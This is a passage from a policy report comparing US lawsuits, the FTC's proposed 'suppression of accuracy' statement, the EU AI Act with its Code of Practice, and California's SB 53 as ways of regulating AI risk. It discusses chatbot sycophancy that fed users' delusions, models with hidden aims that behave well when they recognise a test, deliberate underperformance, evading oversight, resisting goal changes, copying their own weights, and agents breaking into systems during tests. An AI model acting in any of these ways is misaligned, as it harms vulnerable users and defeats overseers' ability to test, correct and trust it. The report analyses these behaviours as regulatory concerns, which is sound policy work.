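The courts have moved faster. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its characters. The company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at that early stage, that the output was speech, and let most of the case proceed, including the product-liability claims. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families. By August there had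 been five wrongful-death settlements over AI companions, according to *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026).

A settlement gives the families the remedy that supporters of the consumer framing promise. It is less useful to everyone else, because it ends the case before a jury decides whether the design was defective or what testing would have been reasonable. Litigation is more open than a classified review, but by paying to settle, companies can keep largely private the documents that a trial would have brought out.

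The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI that August for defective design and failure to warn. They allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into one week to release its GPT-4o model before a Google launch. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that Adam had misused ChatGPT. No court appears to have decided yet whether ChatGPT was defective.

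A judgment is also worth only as much as the defendant can pay, and Character.AI seems to be in bankruptcy. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes a $10 million offer for a package that includes the app and its users' chat histories. It also quotes a bankruptcy filing that describes the kind of test the consumer-protection framing encourages, in which a researcher posed as a 12-year-old and the chatbot replied that "no one can see us".

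State legislators have begun to regulate these products. California's SB 243 lets injured users sue companion-chatbot companies without waiting for a regulator. But Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and expects a patchwork of laws that burdens companies and does little for children. She prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms. Her criticism is fair when applied to blanket bans, which give a company no information about how its chatbot behaves, but it is weaker against lawsuits, because a court by definition examines a documented harm.

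### Flattery as an alignment failure

These cases involve a problem that AI researchers usually discuss in different terms. Developers train chatbots partly on people's reactions, and people tend to like being agreed with. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), by ZwillGen, a law firm that advises technology companies, notes that models drift towards telling users what they want to hear. Researchers call this sycophancy. It is an alignment failure, meaning that the system pursues something other than what its developer intended, in this case approval instead of helpfulness.

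In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become excessively flattering. It had praised bad ideas and encouraged users' doubts and anger. OpenAI had tested the update before release, and users in a trial had liked it, but the company later admitted that none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

In seven lawsuits filed that November, plaintiffs accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. Four of the suits concerned suicides, and three were brought by people who said the chatbot had fed their delusions. To win on defective design, the plaintiffs have to prove that the danger was foreseeable and that OpenAI could reasonably have built something safer, but not that anyone at OpenAI wanted a flattering model.

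Those suits give any developer a reason to run propensity evaluations for flattery and emotional dependence. The developer needs to know how its model behaves over weeks of conversation with a lonely or disturbed user. Executive Order 14409's review of cyber capabilities would not have caught these problems. This kind of alignment failure has reached court under the consumer-protection framing but not under the national-security one.

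It did so because the failure injured identifiable customers, and their relatives could afterwards read in the chat logs how it happened. The same law would be much harder to apply to an alignment failure that left no such record, or that caused no harm until it harmed a great many people.

### The FTC's theory of "suppression of accuracy"

The FTC has meanwhile begun to use Section 5 for a different purpose. In Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, Trump called for a light national policy on AI and attacked state laws that obstructed it. He told the FTC's chairman to explain, within 90 days, when Section 5's ban on deception preempts, or overrides, state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". Trump's example was Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which he said might force models to produce false results.

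The FTC released its answer, the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 1 July 2026, nearly four months late. The Federal Register published it as a proposal six days later and still listed it as one at the end of August, a month after comments closed. The FTC does not appear to have adopted it since.

The argument starts from advertising, in which AI companies have told customers, in words and by implication, that their systems try to give the best output they can. The FTC cites xAI's description of its Grok chatbot as "truth-seeking" and Anthropic's of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". Customers therefore reasonably expect a system to pursue the customer's goals, and most accept its answers without checking. A company that secretly steers the system towards another goal misleads them. According to ZwillGen, the test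 is whether the company built the system to "intentionally" give worse answers to serve another goal.

*FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes two ways a company can avoid liability. Hallucinations, the false statements that models produce because of technical limits, don't count as deception unless the company misstates how often they occur. A company may also steer its model if it clearly tells people it is doing so. A disclosure in the terms of service isn't enough if the marketing still gives the impression that users are getting the most accurate answer possible.

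Suppose a company sells banks a tool that it says gives the best available prediction of who will default on a loan. If the company has quietly adjusted the predictions for another purpose, the banks aren't getting what they paid for, even if that purpose is good. The think tank FDD works mainly on national security, but its *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) makes a similar point about the public. It calls the integrity of AI systems a consumer-protection issue because people now rely on them for medical, legal and financial guidance.

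The FTC's main example, however, is the correction of bias. It warns that a developer worried about being sued under state law might put "so-called 'equity'" ahead of accuracy and keep quiet about it. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said public comments would help shape a policy that advances Trump's goal of American dominance in AI (FTC, 2026), which is an unusual aim for a rule about deceiving customers.

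### Colorado's law

Colorado's original 2024 Act gave AI companies broad duties to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The duties covered disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral rule disadvantages a protected group. Companies that used AI for important decisions, such as hiring or lending, would have had to assess those systems for discrimination every year.

Sequeira (2026) points out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed its landmark AI rules when the FTC objected to them. According to Arnold & Porter, the FTC also objects to their replacement, SB 26-189, because a developer could be liable for discriminatory results when its customers use the product. The FTC fears that developers will reduce that risk by altering outputs on jobs, housing, credit and health care without disclosing it.

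Both governments say they are protecting consumers, but they give companies opposite incentives. A developer that may have to pay for discriminatory results has a good reason to test for bias and correct what it finds. Under the FTC's theory, that correction could be evidence of deception, and a developer that never tested would have nothing to disclose. Beaudet, writing for the Digital Chamber, a trade association, says its members already run bias tests to meet federal and state law. Even within the consumer-protection framing, then, what companies test depends largely on which injury officials want to prevent.

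### Objections to the FTC's theory

Critics on the left and the right oppose the proposal for different reasons. The technical objection, which ZwillGen puts most clearly, is that a model has no accurate natural state for a company to tamper with. After its first training, a model predicts likely words, and developers make it more reliable by training it further, which is itself steering. The firm asked three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the 20th century and got three different lists, none of them wrong. It also asks whether a developer that trains a model out of flattery, so that it stops agreeing with everything, has overridden the user's wishes or made the model more accurate.

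Facial recognition is the best example of a system that became more accurate when its bias was corrected. Early systems learned mostly from the faces of white men and did badly with everyone else. When developers used broader data, the systems became more accurate overall. But a lender that adjusts its model to approve two groups at similar rates can lose some predictive accuracy, and the FTC is entitled to expect the lender to be honest about that loss.

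EPIC bases its argument on what consumers expect, which is the standard the FTC uses. It says people assume that the companies they deal with obey the law, including state law, and that a landlord's software won't discriminate against them. In a poll EPIC cites, 66% wanted AI systems tested for racial and gender bias before use in hiring, housing or lending. EPIC also argues that algorithmic discrimination is itself unfair under Section 5, because being refused a home is a substantial injury, applicants can't choose the software that screens them, and the benefits don't outweigh the harm. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF point out that the FTC's proposal cites no survey of what consumers expect, although the FTC demands that companies have evidence for their claims.

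Their joint comment focuses on free speech. They argue that the First Amendment protects the choices that go into an expressive product, and that Section 5 covers what a company says about the product, not what the product itself says. They imagine an agency telling newspapers that readers expect the truth, so any paper with an undisclosed agenda must change its editing or print a disclaimer. A later FTC could use the same power to police what chatbots say about vaccines or the climate. In a separate post, *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) urge the FTC to return to its mission of protecting consumers.

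The three groups do want more disclosure. They suggest requiring companies to publish standard fact sheets about their models, or to publish their system prompts, which are the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot. In a study they cite, 89% of participants supported some openness about system prompts. They think it is too early to require companies to publish benchmark scores, because many benchmarks don't measure what their designers intend.

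ICLE's criticism of the FTC is more telling because ICLE also dislikes a patchwork of state laws. It accepts that the FTC can act against false advertising but doubts that the agency has found any. It regards "truth-seeking" as sales talk too vague to be material, and notes that the same companies warn users about mistakes. It also thinks competition gives users some protection, since those who find a chatbot slanted can try another.

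Arnold & Porter thinks the FTC would probably answer that it is going after misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. That answer works when a company has made a specific promise, but it is much weaker when officials have to decide which output would have been best.

The free-speech objection could also weaken the rest of the consumer-protection case. ICLE argues that the First Amendment would bar most attempts to treat an inaccurate answer as an injury. If courts accept that a chatbot's words have the same protection as a newspaper's, families who sue over those words will face the First Amendment defence that Character.AI tried in Florida. Courts can separate a chatbot's design from its speech to some extent, since a plaintiff can challenge a missing age check or crisis feature without asking a judge to rule on an opinion. Flattery is harder to separate,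 because the defect is what the chatbot says.

The claim about state law is the weakest part of the proposal. A policy statement doesn't have the force of law, and Congress has let state consumer laws operate alongside the FTC Act for decades. ICLE knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to comply with the FTC Act. The FTC's own remedy also undermines its claim, because if a clear disclosure cures the deception, a company in Colorado can correct for bias, tell its customers, and comply with both state and federal law. Only a law that required the company to hide the correction would create a direct conflict, and the FTC hasn't identified one. The FTC could still argue that state liability makes hidden changes more likely and so obstructs the purpose of Section 5, but ICLE notes that courts are increasingly sceptical of arguments from a statute's general purpose.

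### Would the theory reach a model with hidden aims?

The FTC worries mainly about systems that quietly serve some aim other than the user's. AI safety researchers have a similar fear, but the FTC has in mind a developer that deliberately adds an ideological goal, while the researchers fear that training will produce a model that conceals a goal nobody chose.

Suppose a shopping assistant steers customers towards goods with high commissions. If the developer built it to do this and didn't tell customers, the FTC's theory plainly applies. If the assistant learned this behaviour in training and nobody noticed, the theory probably doesn't apply, because the developer didn't "intentionally" produce a worse output. The developer would compare the behaviour to a hallucination, an unwanted result of imperfect technology. If the developer's testers found the behaviour and it sold the assistant anyway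 without a warning, the FTC would have a much better case, because the developer would have made a choice. This theory alone therefore makes it legally safer for a developer not to test for such behaviour.

Ordinary deception law gives a better incentive. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent, so a company that advertises an assistant as working in the customer's interest needs a reasonable basis for saying so. A propensity evaluation would be the natural basis. ZwillGen recommends this older approach for AI in general, looking at what a company claims and whether it has tested the claim. But the model may distinguish the test from real use, which is also a problem for UK AISI's sabotage tests. A company could then run a respectable test, get a clean result and have its reasonable basis, even though the model still had the hidden aim.

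The unfairness standard fits hidden aims even better, because users can't reasonably avoid a danger that the model conceals from them. The Rite Aid case is a precedent for treating a failure to test as part of the violation. But the FTC takes "no position" on whether the practices described in its proposal are also unfair, according to a footnote that ICLE quotes.

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which draws on CBS and ABC reports, adds that the agency also plans to seek information from METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous behaviour. Slashdot's *FTC Is Investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies Over Product Risks* (2026) reports that the FTC was preparing to request documents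 and testimony from executives. The FTC hasn't said which conduct it is examining.

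## How European Union law combines product safety and systemic risk

The European Union (EU) covers everyday and extreme harms in one law, the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689). The Act places duties on companies that sell programs for screening job applicants and on companies that release models that might help someone make a weapon. Legislators adopted it mainly under the EU's power to regulate its single market, so most duties begin when a company offers AI to customers in Europe.

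The main argument for this approach is that officials don't have to decide whether a danger belongs to security or consumer protection before anyone tests for it. The same model may answer a teenager's messages in one app and search for software flaws in another. EU duties also apply before sale and are binding, which avoids two weaknesses of the American arrangements: the FTC usually acts after people have been harmed, and review under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary.

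A law that covers both product safety and systemic risk needs enforcers who understand subjects as different as toys and nerve agents. The EU AI Act addresses this with separate rules for products and for the most capable models.

### The product track

The Act distinguishes models from systems, the finished products people use, such as chatbots or hiring programs. The product track applies to systems, and its strictness depends on what they are for.

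EU law bans a few uses of AI. Since 2 December 2026, these have included generating realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company lacks adequate safeguards, so a company that sells one has good reason to test its safeguards.

Short of a ban, the strictest duties apply to two groups of high-risk systems. The first group is used in sensitive areas, and SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* lists biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, migration, asylum and border control among them. The second group performs safety functions in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts and toys. Makers of both must manage risks, check accuracy and robustness, look for bias in their data, and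 design the system so that a person can oversee and stop it.

Before selling a high-risk system, the maker must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets these requirements. For some products, an outside laboratory known as a notified body does the checking. In the sensitive areas, only biometric systems may need a notified body, and makers of hiring or exam software assess their own systems. National market-surveillance authorities, which remove unsafe goods from sale, then police the systems on the market. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, can get the paperwork through these authorities. Public agencies and some private users must also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it.

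The EU takes nearly the opposite view of bias correction from the FTC, which treats undisclosed correction as possible deception. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, describes bias detection and correction as "a substantial public interest". It lets companies process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health data, for that purpose under strict conditions. If a company sells the same lending model in the United States and the EU, regulators could disagree about whether its bias correction is a fault.

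### The model track

The model track applies to general-purpose models that carry systemic risk. Under the definition set out beside the European Union's *Article 55*, a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities and have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the products that other companies build on the model.

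Officials presume that a model meets this definition if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains, and the Commission can revise the criteria as the technology changes.

Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from intruders. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces these duties across the EU.

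| | Product track | Model track |
|---|---|---|
| Whose harm counts? | People whose health, safety or fundamental rights a system affects | The public across the EU, including its security |
| What do testers examine? | Accuracy, robustness, bias, human oversight | Capabilities and tendencies that could lead to large-scale harm |
| Who enforces? | National authorities, and the AI Office for some systems | The AI Office |
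| Who is told? | National authorities, with a partly public register | The AI Office in full, the public in summary at most |

The AI Office works on both product safety and systemic risk. Under the Omnibus, it alone supervises most systems that a company builds on its own model, such as ChatGPT. It can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff about such a system, and it must publish its decisions when it finds a violation. The office can therefore investigate both how a chatbot treats its users and whether the underlying model could help with a cyberattack, while no American agency has both responsibilities.

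### The Code of Practice

Article 55 doesn't specify how many tests are enough. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts drew it up, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs and follows the Code has a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties and must show compliance by other means.

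Only the Safety and Security chapter concerns systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives the full text, along with a statement by the experts who led the drafting. They call it "the best framework of its kind in the world". Signatories must assess four risks for every model with systemic risk:

- **Weapons:** the model could make it much easier to carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, or could make such an attack worse.
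- **Loss of control:** people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model could enable sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale.
- **Harmful manipulation:** someone could use the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision-makers.

This list includes all three dangers from Biden's definition of a dual-use model, and adds manipulation. Executive Order 14409 covers only the cyber danger.

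Signatories must also consider a longer list of risks, including risks to public mental health, privacy and non-discrimination, and decide for themselves which are systemic. A chatbot that makes lonely users dependent on it would probably come under public mental health rather than harmful manipulation, which is about mass persuasion. A signatory may therefore decide that this kind of alignment failure, which has reached American courts, need not be studied as a systemic risk.

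### What signatories must do about loss of control

A signatory to the Code first writes scenarios for how people might lose control of its model. It then runs evaluations, which must cover the model's capabilities and, where they matter to the risk, its propensities. The Code lists evading human oversight and recognising a test as capabilities that could create systemic risk. The propensities it lists include misalignment with human intent, "lawlessness", collusion with other AI systems, and harmful resistance to changes in the model's goals. Some of the testing must be open-ended, so that testers can find behaviour nobody predicted.

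Testers must try to prevent the model from deceiving them, which it could do by deliberately underperforming. They must also show that the results are a fair guide to behaviour outside the test. This requirement is right but difficult to meet when a model can recognise a test, as the Claude models in UK AISI's sabotage study could. The Code gives testers some help, including access to the model's written reasoning and to a version with few safety measures. It suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, which is close to the 30-day maximum that Trump's order allows for the government's review.

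The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four listed risks, it defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It adds a safety margin for errors in its testing and may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. The Code makes companies set the risk thresholds that Khlaaf and Myers West found missing. But each company chooses its own thresholds and sends the AI Office a justification, whereas Starr wanted society to choose them.

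Companies must also base the tiers on capability, and may include propensity if they choose. If a company sets a tier at the ability to copy itself to an outside server without help, a model that can't do this stays below the tier even if it tries at every opportunity. The rule makes sense for weak models, since a model that cannot escape oversight can do only limited damage by trying to. It is much less useful once models have the capability, because safety then depends on what they tend to do and on how well the safeguards hold. There is no standard scale for measuring either, in the Code or elsewhere.

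Independent evaluators must also test the model unless the company searches early and finds nobody qualified, or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. To use the second exception, the company compares the two models' scores on capability benchmarks and confirms that it knows of no difference in their propensities that would materially raise the risk.

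That exception is too generous for loss of control. An update can change how a model behaves without making it more capable, as OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o showed, and the company won't know of such a change if nobody has looked for it.

After release, signatories must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to their most capable models. They can't retaliate against evaluators for publishing unwelcome results, provided the evaluators follow some basic rules, and they normally can't delay publication by more than 30 working days. American officials, by contrast, share their classified assessments only "as appropriate".

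A company must give the AI Office a model report by the day it releases a model, though the full report can come up to 15 working days late if the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and what would change its mind. It includes all the relevant evaluation results and at least five randomly chosen examples from each evaluation, so officials can see what the model did. For its most capable models, the company updates the report at least every six months. The company doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release a model.

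The Code also covers unreleased models to some extent. Signatories must run lighter evaluations of these models at set points during development and protect them against theft, including by the models themselves. This partly answers O'Brien's worry about internal use, although the full assessment is due only before a release.

A signatory must tell the AI Office when its model has directly or indirectly led to serious harm. The deadline for reporting runs from the day the company learns that the model was involved.

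| Result of the incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of secure storage | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

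The company sends updates at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The EU's combination of the two framings works best in incident reporting, because the suicide of a chatbot user and an attack on a power grid go to the same office under the same rules. Neither Executive Order 14409 nor Section 5 requires a developer to report either incident.

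Reporting does not count as an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice. The deadlines have a bigger gap for loss of control, because they depend on harm. If a model deceives its overseers and they catch it before it causes harm, none of the deadlines in the table applies to this near miss, though the company may have to update its model report.

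According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), makers of high-risk systems have a separate reporting duty under Article 73, and the Commission published draft guidance on it in September 2025. The duty can have little practical effect until the rules that define a high-risk system apply.

### Military, defence and national-security uses

Article 2 of the Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether a government agency or a private contractor runs them. The exclusion exists because the EU's treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, so the EU can't use a market law to tell the French army or the Polish intelligence service how to test its software.

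The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, not on the type of danger. The Act covers a commercial model that might help terrorists make a weapon, because its definition of systemic risk includes public security. The word "exclusively" also keeps many products within the Act. If a company sells the same image-recognition system to an army and an airport, the Act still covers the airport's use. Ordinary police work isn't national security, so the Act applies to it, with some special rules.

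The EU requires developers to assess loss of control in the most capable public models, but it has no common requirement for the AI that its 27 governments use for defence. Each member state decides whether its military and intelligence AI is tested, against what standard, and who sees the results. This gap is smaller when an army buys a commercial model, because the developer will already have assessed it for the civilian market. The United States does nearly the reverse, requiring only the government's own AI to be controllable.

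### Who has signed the Code

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It called other parts of the Act and Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and said the copyright rules went too far, according to Legal60's *Elon Musk’s xAI to sign European Union’s safety and security code*. Meta refused to sign any of the Code. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't on the list.

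xAI's choice is some evidence that the extreme-risk part of the law is the easier part for industry to accept. It isn't evidence that companies sign freely. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories expected less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

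### The Commission's powers and first steps

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it has been able to demand documents, get access to models for its own evaluations and order companies to reduce a risk. It can also keep a model off the market and fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

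It had prepared for this in July by adopting procedural rules for its evaluations. According to the law firm Sorainen, the rules cover access to models through APIs, the connections that let outside software use a model.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, says companies whose models carry systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, counts more than 30 recipients but dates the requests to 1 September. The requests came after AI agents broke into real companies' systems during tests that summer. OpenAI had notified the EU under the AI Act of one such break-in, according to a headline linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs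 d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not publicly raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents before. By late November it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, how the companies had changed their safety practices, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

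The Commission does not appear to have fined a developer or removed a model from the market. But it was asking developers about loss of control, under a law that carries penalties, less than four months after it gained the power to do so.

### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

On the product track, the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus, adopted in July, delayed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive areas and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The European Union said the delay was needed because the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the necessary authorities and assessment bodies. Systems already on sale before the new dates are exempt until their makers significantly change the design, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

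Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that the delay doesn't affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. So for now, a developer has to assess whether people could lose control of its most capable model, while the maker of a program that rejects job applicants has no duty under the high-risk rules to test it for bias. Bans on the worst uses, some transparency rules, and older law on discrimination and data protection do apply. But the EU can't yet serve as proof that one law can cover both kinds of harm, because the high-risk rules haven't taken effect.

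### The new Product Liability Directive

The Act sets duties and fines, but compensation falls under a separate law, the Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853), which covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states had until that date to write it into national law.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. The damage can be death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property or lost personal data, so the family of a chatbot user who died could sue under these rules. Discrimination and purely financial losses don't count on their own, which rules out a claim by a rejected job applicant.

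Judges can order a company to disclose evidence, and they presume the product was defective if the company refuses or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. Claimants can't use a breach of the high-risk rules to trigger this presumption until those rules apply, so by delaying them the Omnibus has also weakened the new directive.

A company can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may limit this defence. If a model has hidden aims but behaves well whenever it recognises a test, its developer may be able to argue that no available test would have revealed the problem. If that argument succeeded, the injured user would receive no compensation for the kind of failure that developers following the Code must look for.

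### Companies largely test themselves

In an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, The Future Society and two other advocacy groups pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. According to Uuk, they want the EU to be able to verify those claims, such as those about computing power and evaluation results. The same objection applies to the product-safety rules, under which the makers of most systems in the sensitive areas do their own assessments.

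The usual reply is that developers know their models best and that officials can check their work. The AI Office can ask for more examples from any evaluation, run its own tests and hire outside experts. A company that sends it false information risks a fine. The outside evaluators are a further check, although the company chooses them.

These are advantages over a voluntary review, but they encourage companies to report honestly more than they provide independent testing. A company can report truthfully on a weak test, and officials have to run a better one to discover that it was weak. The Commission does not appear to have published any evaluation of its own so far.

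### Too few staff

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The chairs of the Code's safety chapter had wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit and 200 across the team implementing the Act. In a report cited by Lawfare, the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for general-purpose models by 2030.

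The unit may have few companies to watch. When the chairs wrote the chapter, they assumed that only 5 to 15 developers would have to follow it, which would give the unit two to seven people for each. But they warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years unless the Commission raised it or added other criteria. In the Omnibus, legislators promised the AI Office "adequate resources", but only "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the promise itself provides no money.

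The quality of the AI Office's staff may be a bigger problem than their number. In the statement on the Future of Life Institute's site, the chairs contrast the office with UK AISI, which has no regulation to enforce but has recruited experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. UK AISI approached people directly, hired quickly and paid far more than the government usually does. The Commission could do the same if it changed its hiring rules.

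### No classified expertise

The AI Office is also a civilian market regulator, with no nuclear weapons laboratory or signals-intelligence agency to draw on. France is the only member state with nuclear weapons, and the Act does not oblige it to share what it knows about them. The Code allows for this by accepting "proxy evaluations for classified materials", in which testers use unclassified questions that resemble the classified ones.

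American secrecy could make the problem worse. Signatories may redact parts of a model report if national-security laws that bind them require it, and most leading developers are American. If the NSA told one of them that its model had crossed the classified cyber threshold, the developer might be unable to tell EU regulators, even though the model would be on sale in Europe.

This objection is largely correct for nuclear weapons, and the best remedy would be an agreement with the French, British or American government. It is weaker for cyberattacks, because private firms and academics have much of the expertise and the AI Office can hire them. It barely applies to loss of control. To find out whether a model sabotages its overseers' work or resists correction, testers need access to the model, computing power and enough time, but not state secrets. The AI Office has the legal power to demand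 that access.

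## The case for a separate legal category of catastrophic risk

California and New York have made extreme AI risk a separate legal category, with its own definition, duties and enforcer. Supporters argue that both framings miss the worst failures. An AI system that escapes its developer's control may have no foreign government or criminal behind it, so officials who look for attackers may not look for it. It may not have injured a customer either, and a lawsuit after a disaster would come too late and recover too little. A law that defines the risk by the size of the harm can cover both attacks and accidents, and impose duties before they happen.

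The idea appeals to people from both camps. In a September 2026 letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told Senate leaders that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". Consumer Reports and Public Citizen signed the letter, as did the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI.

A government can count loss of control as a security threat without creating a separate legal category. Biden did so in a 2023 executive order, and OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists autonomy and alignment beside cyberattacks and biological misuse as threats to national security. A separate category would still help in practice, because a statute is harder to undo. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, whereas a statute stays in force until a legislature repeals it or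 a court strikes it down. Security agencies also have little reason to publish what they find.

### How California defines a catastrophe

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* noted before the signing that the bill would make California the first state to regulate catastrophic risk from AI. A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care against disasters, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down.

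The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of one, will materially contribute to either of two results:

- at least 51 people are killed or seriously hurt; or
- property worth over $1 billion is destroyed, damaged or lost.

The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things. The first is giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, either a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The third is evading the control of its developer or user.

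The definition explicitly includes loss of control and doesn't require a human wrongdoer. Its clause on cyberattacks probably doesn't apply if a criminal directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, because the model then has human supervision. Executive Order 14409 has the opposite bias because it measures hacking ability but leaves out loss of control.

The words "single incident" exclude most of the harms that have reached court under consumer law. If a flattering chatbot contributed to 60 suicides over two years, each would be a separate incident, so the deaths would not be counted together. The legislature also excluded lawful federal government activity and information already available elsewhere in much the same form.

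California's two numerical thresholds define how large a catastrophe must be, but the law doesn't specify how likely one must be before a developer has to act, only that the risk must be "foreseeable and material". In the safety-engineering terms that Khlaaf and Myers West borrow, California has specified the accident but left each company to set its own acceptable failure rate.

### What companies must publish and report

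A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. The heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The legislature conceded in its findings that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be needed.

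Every large developer must publish a safety framework on its website and follow it. The framework explains, among other things, how the company:

- sets the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
- decides whether its protections are good enough to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
- uses outside assessors;
- protects unreleased model weights from theft;
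- manages the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight.

The company reviews the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators took part. It may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but must describe what it removed and why.

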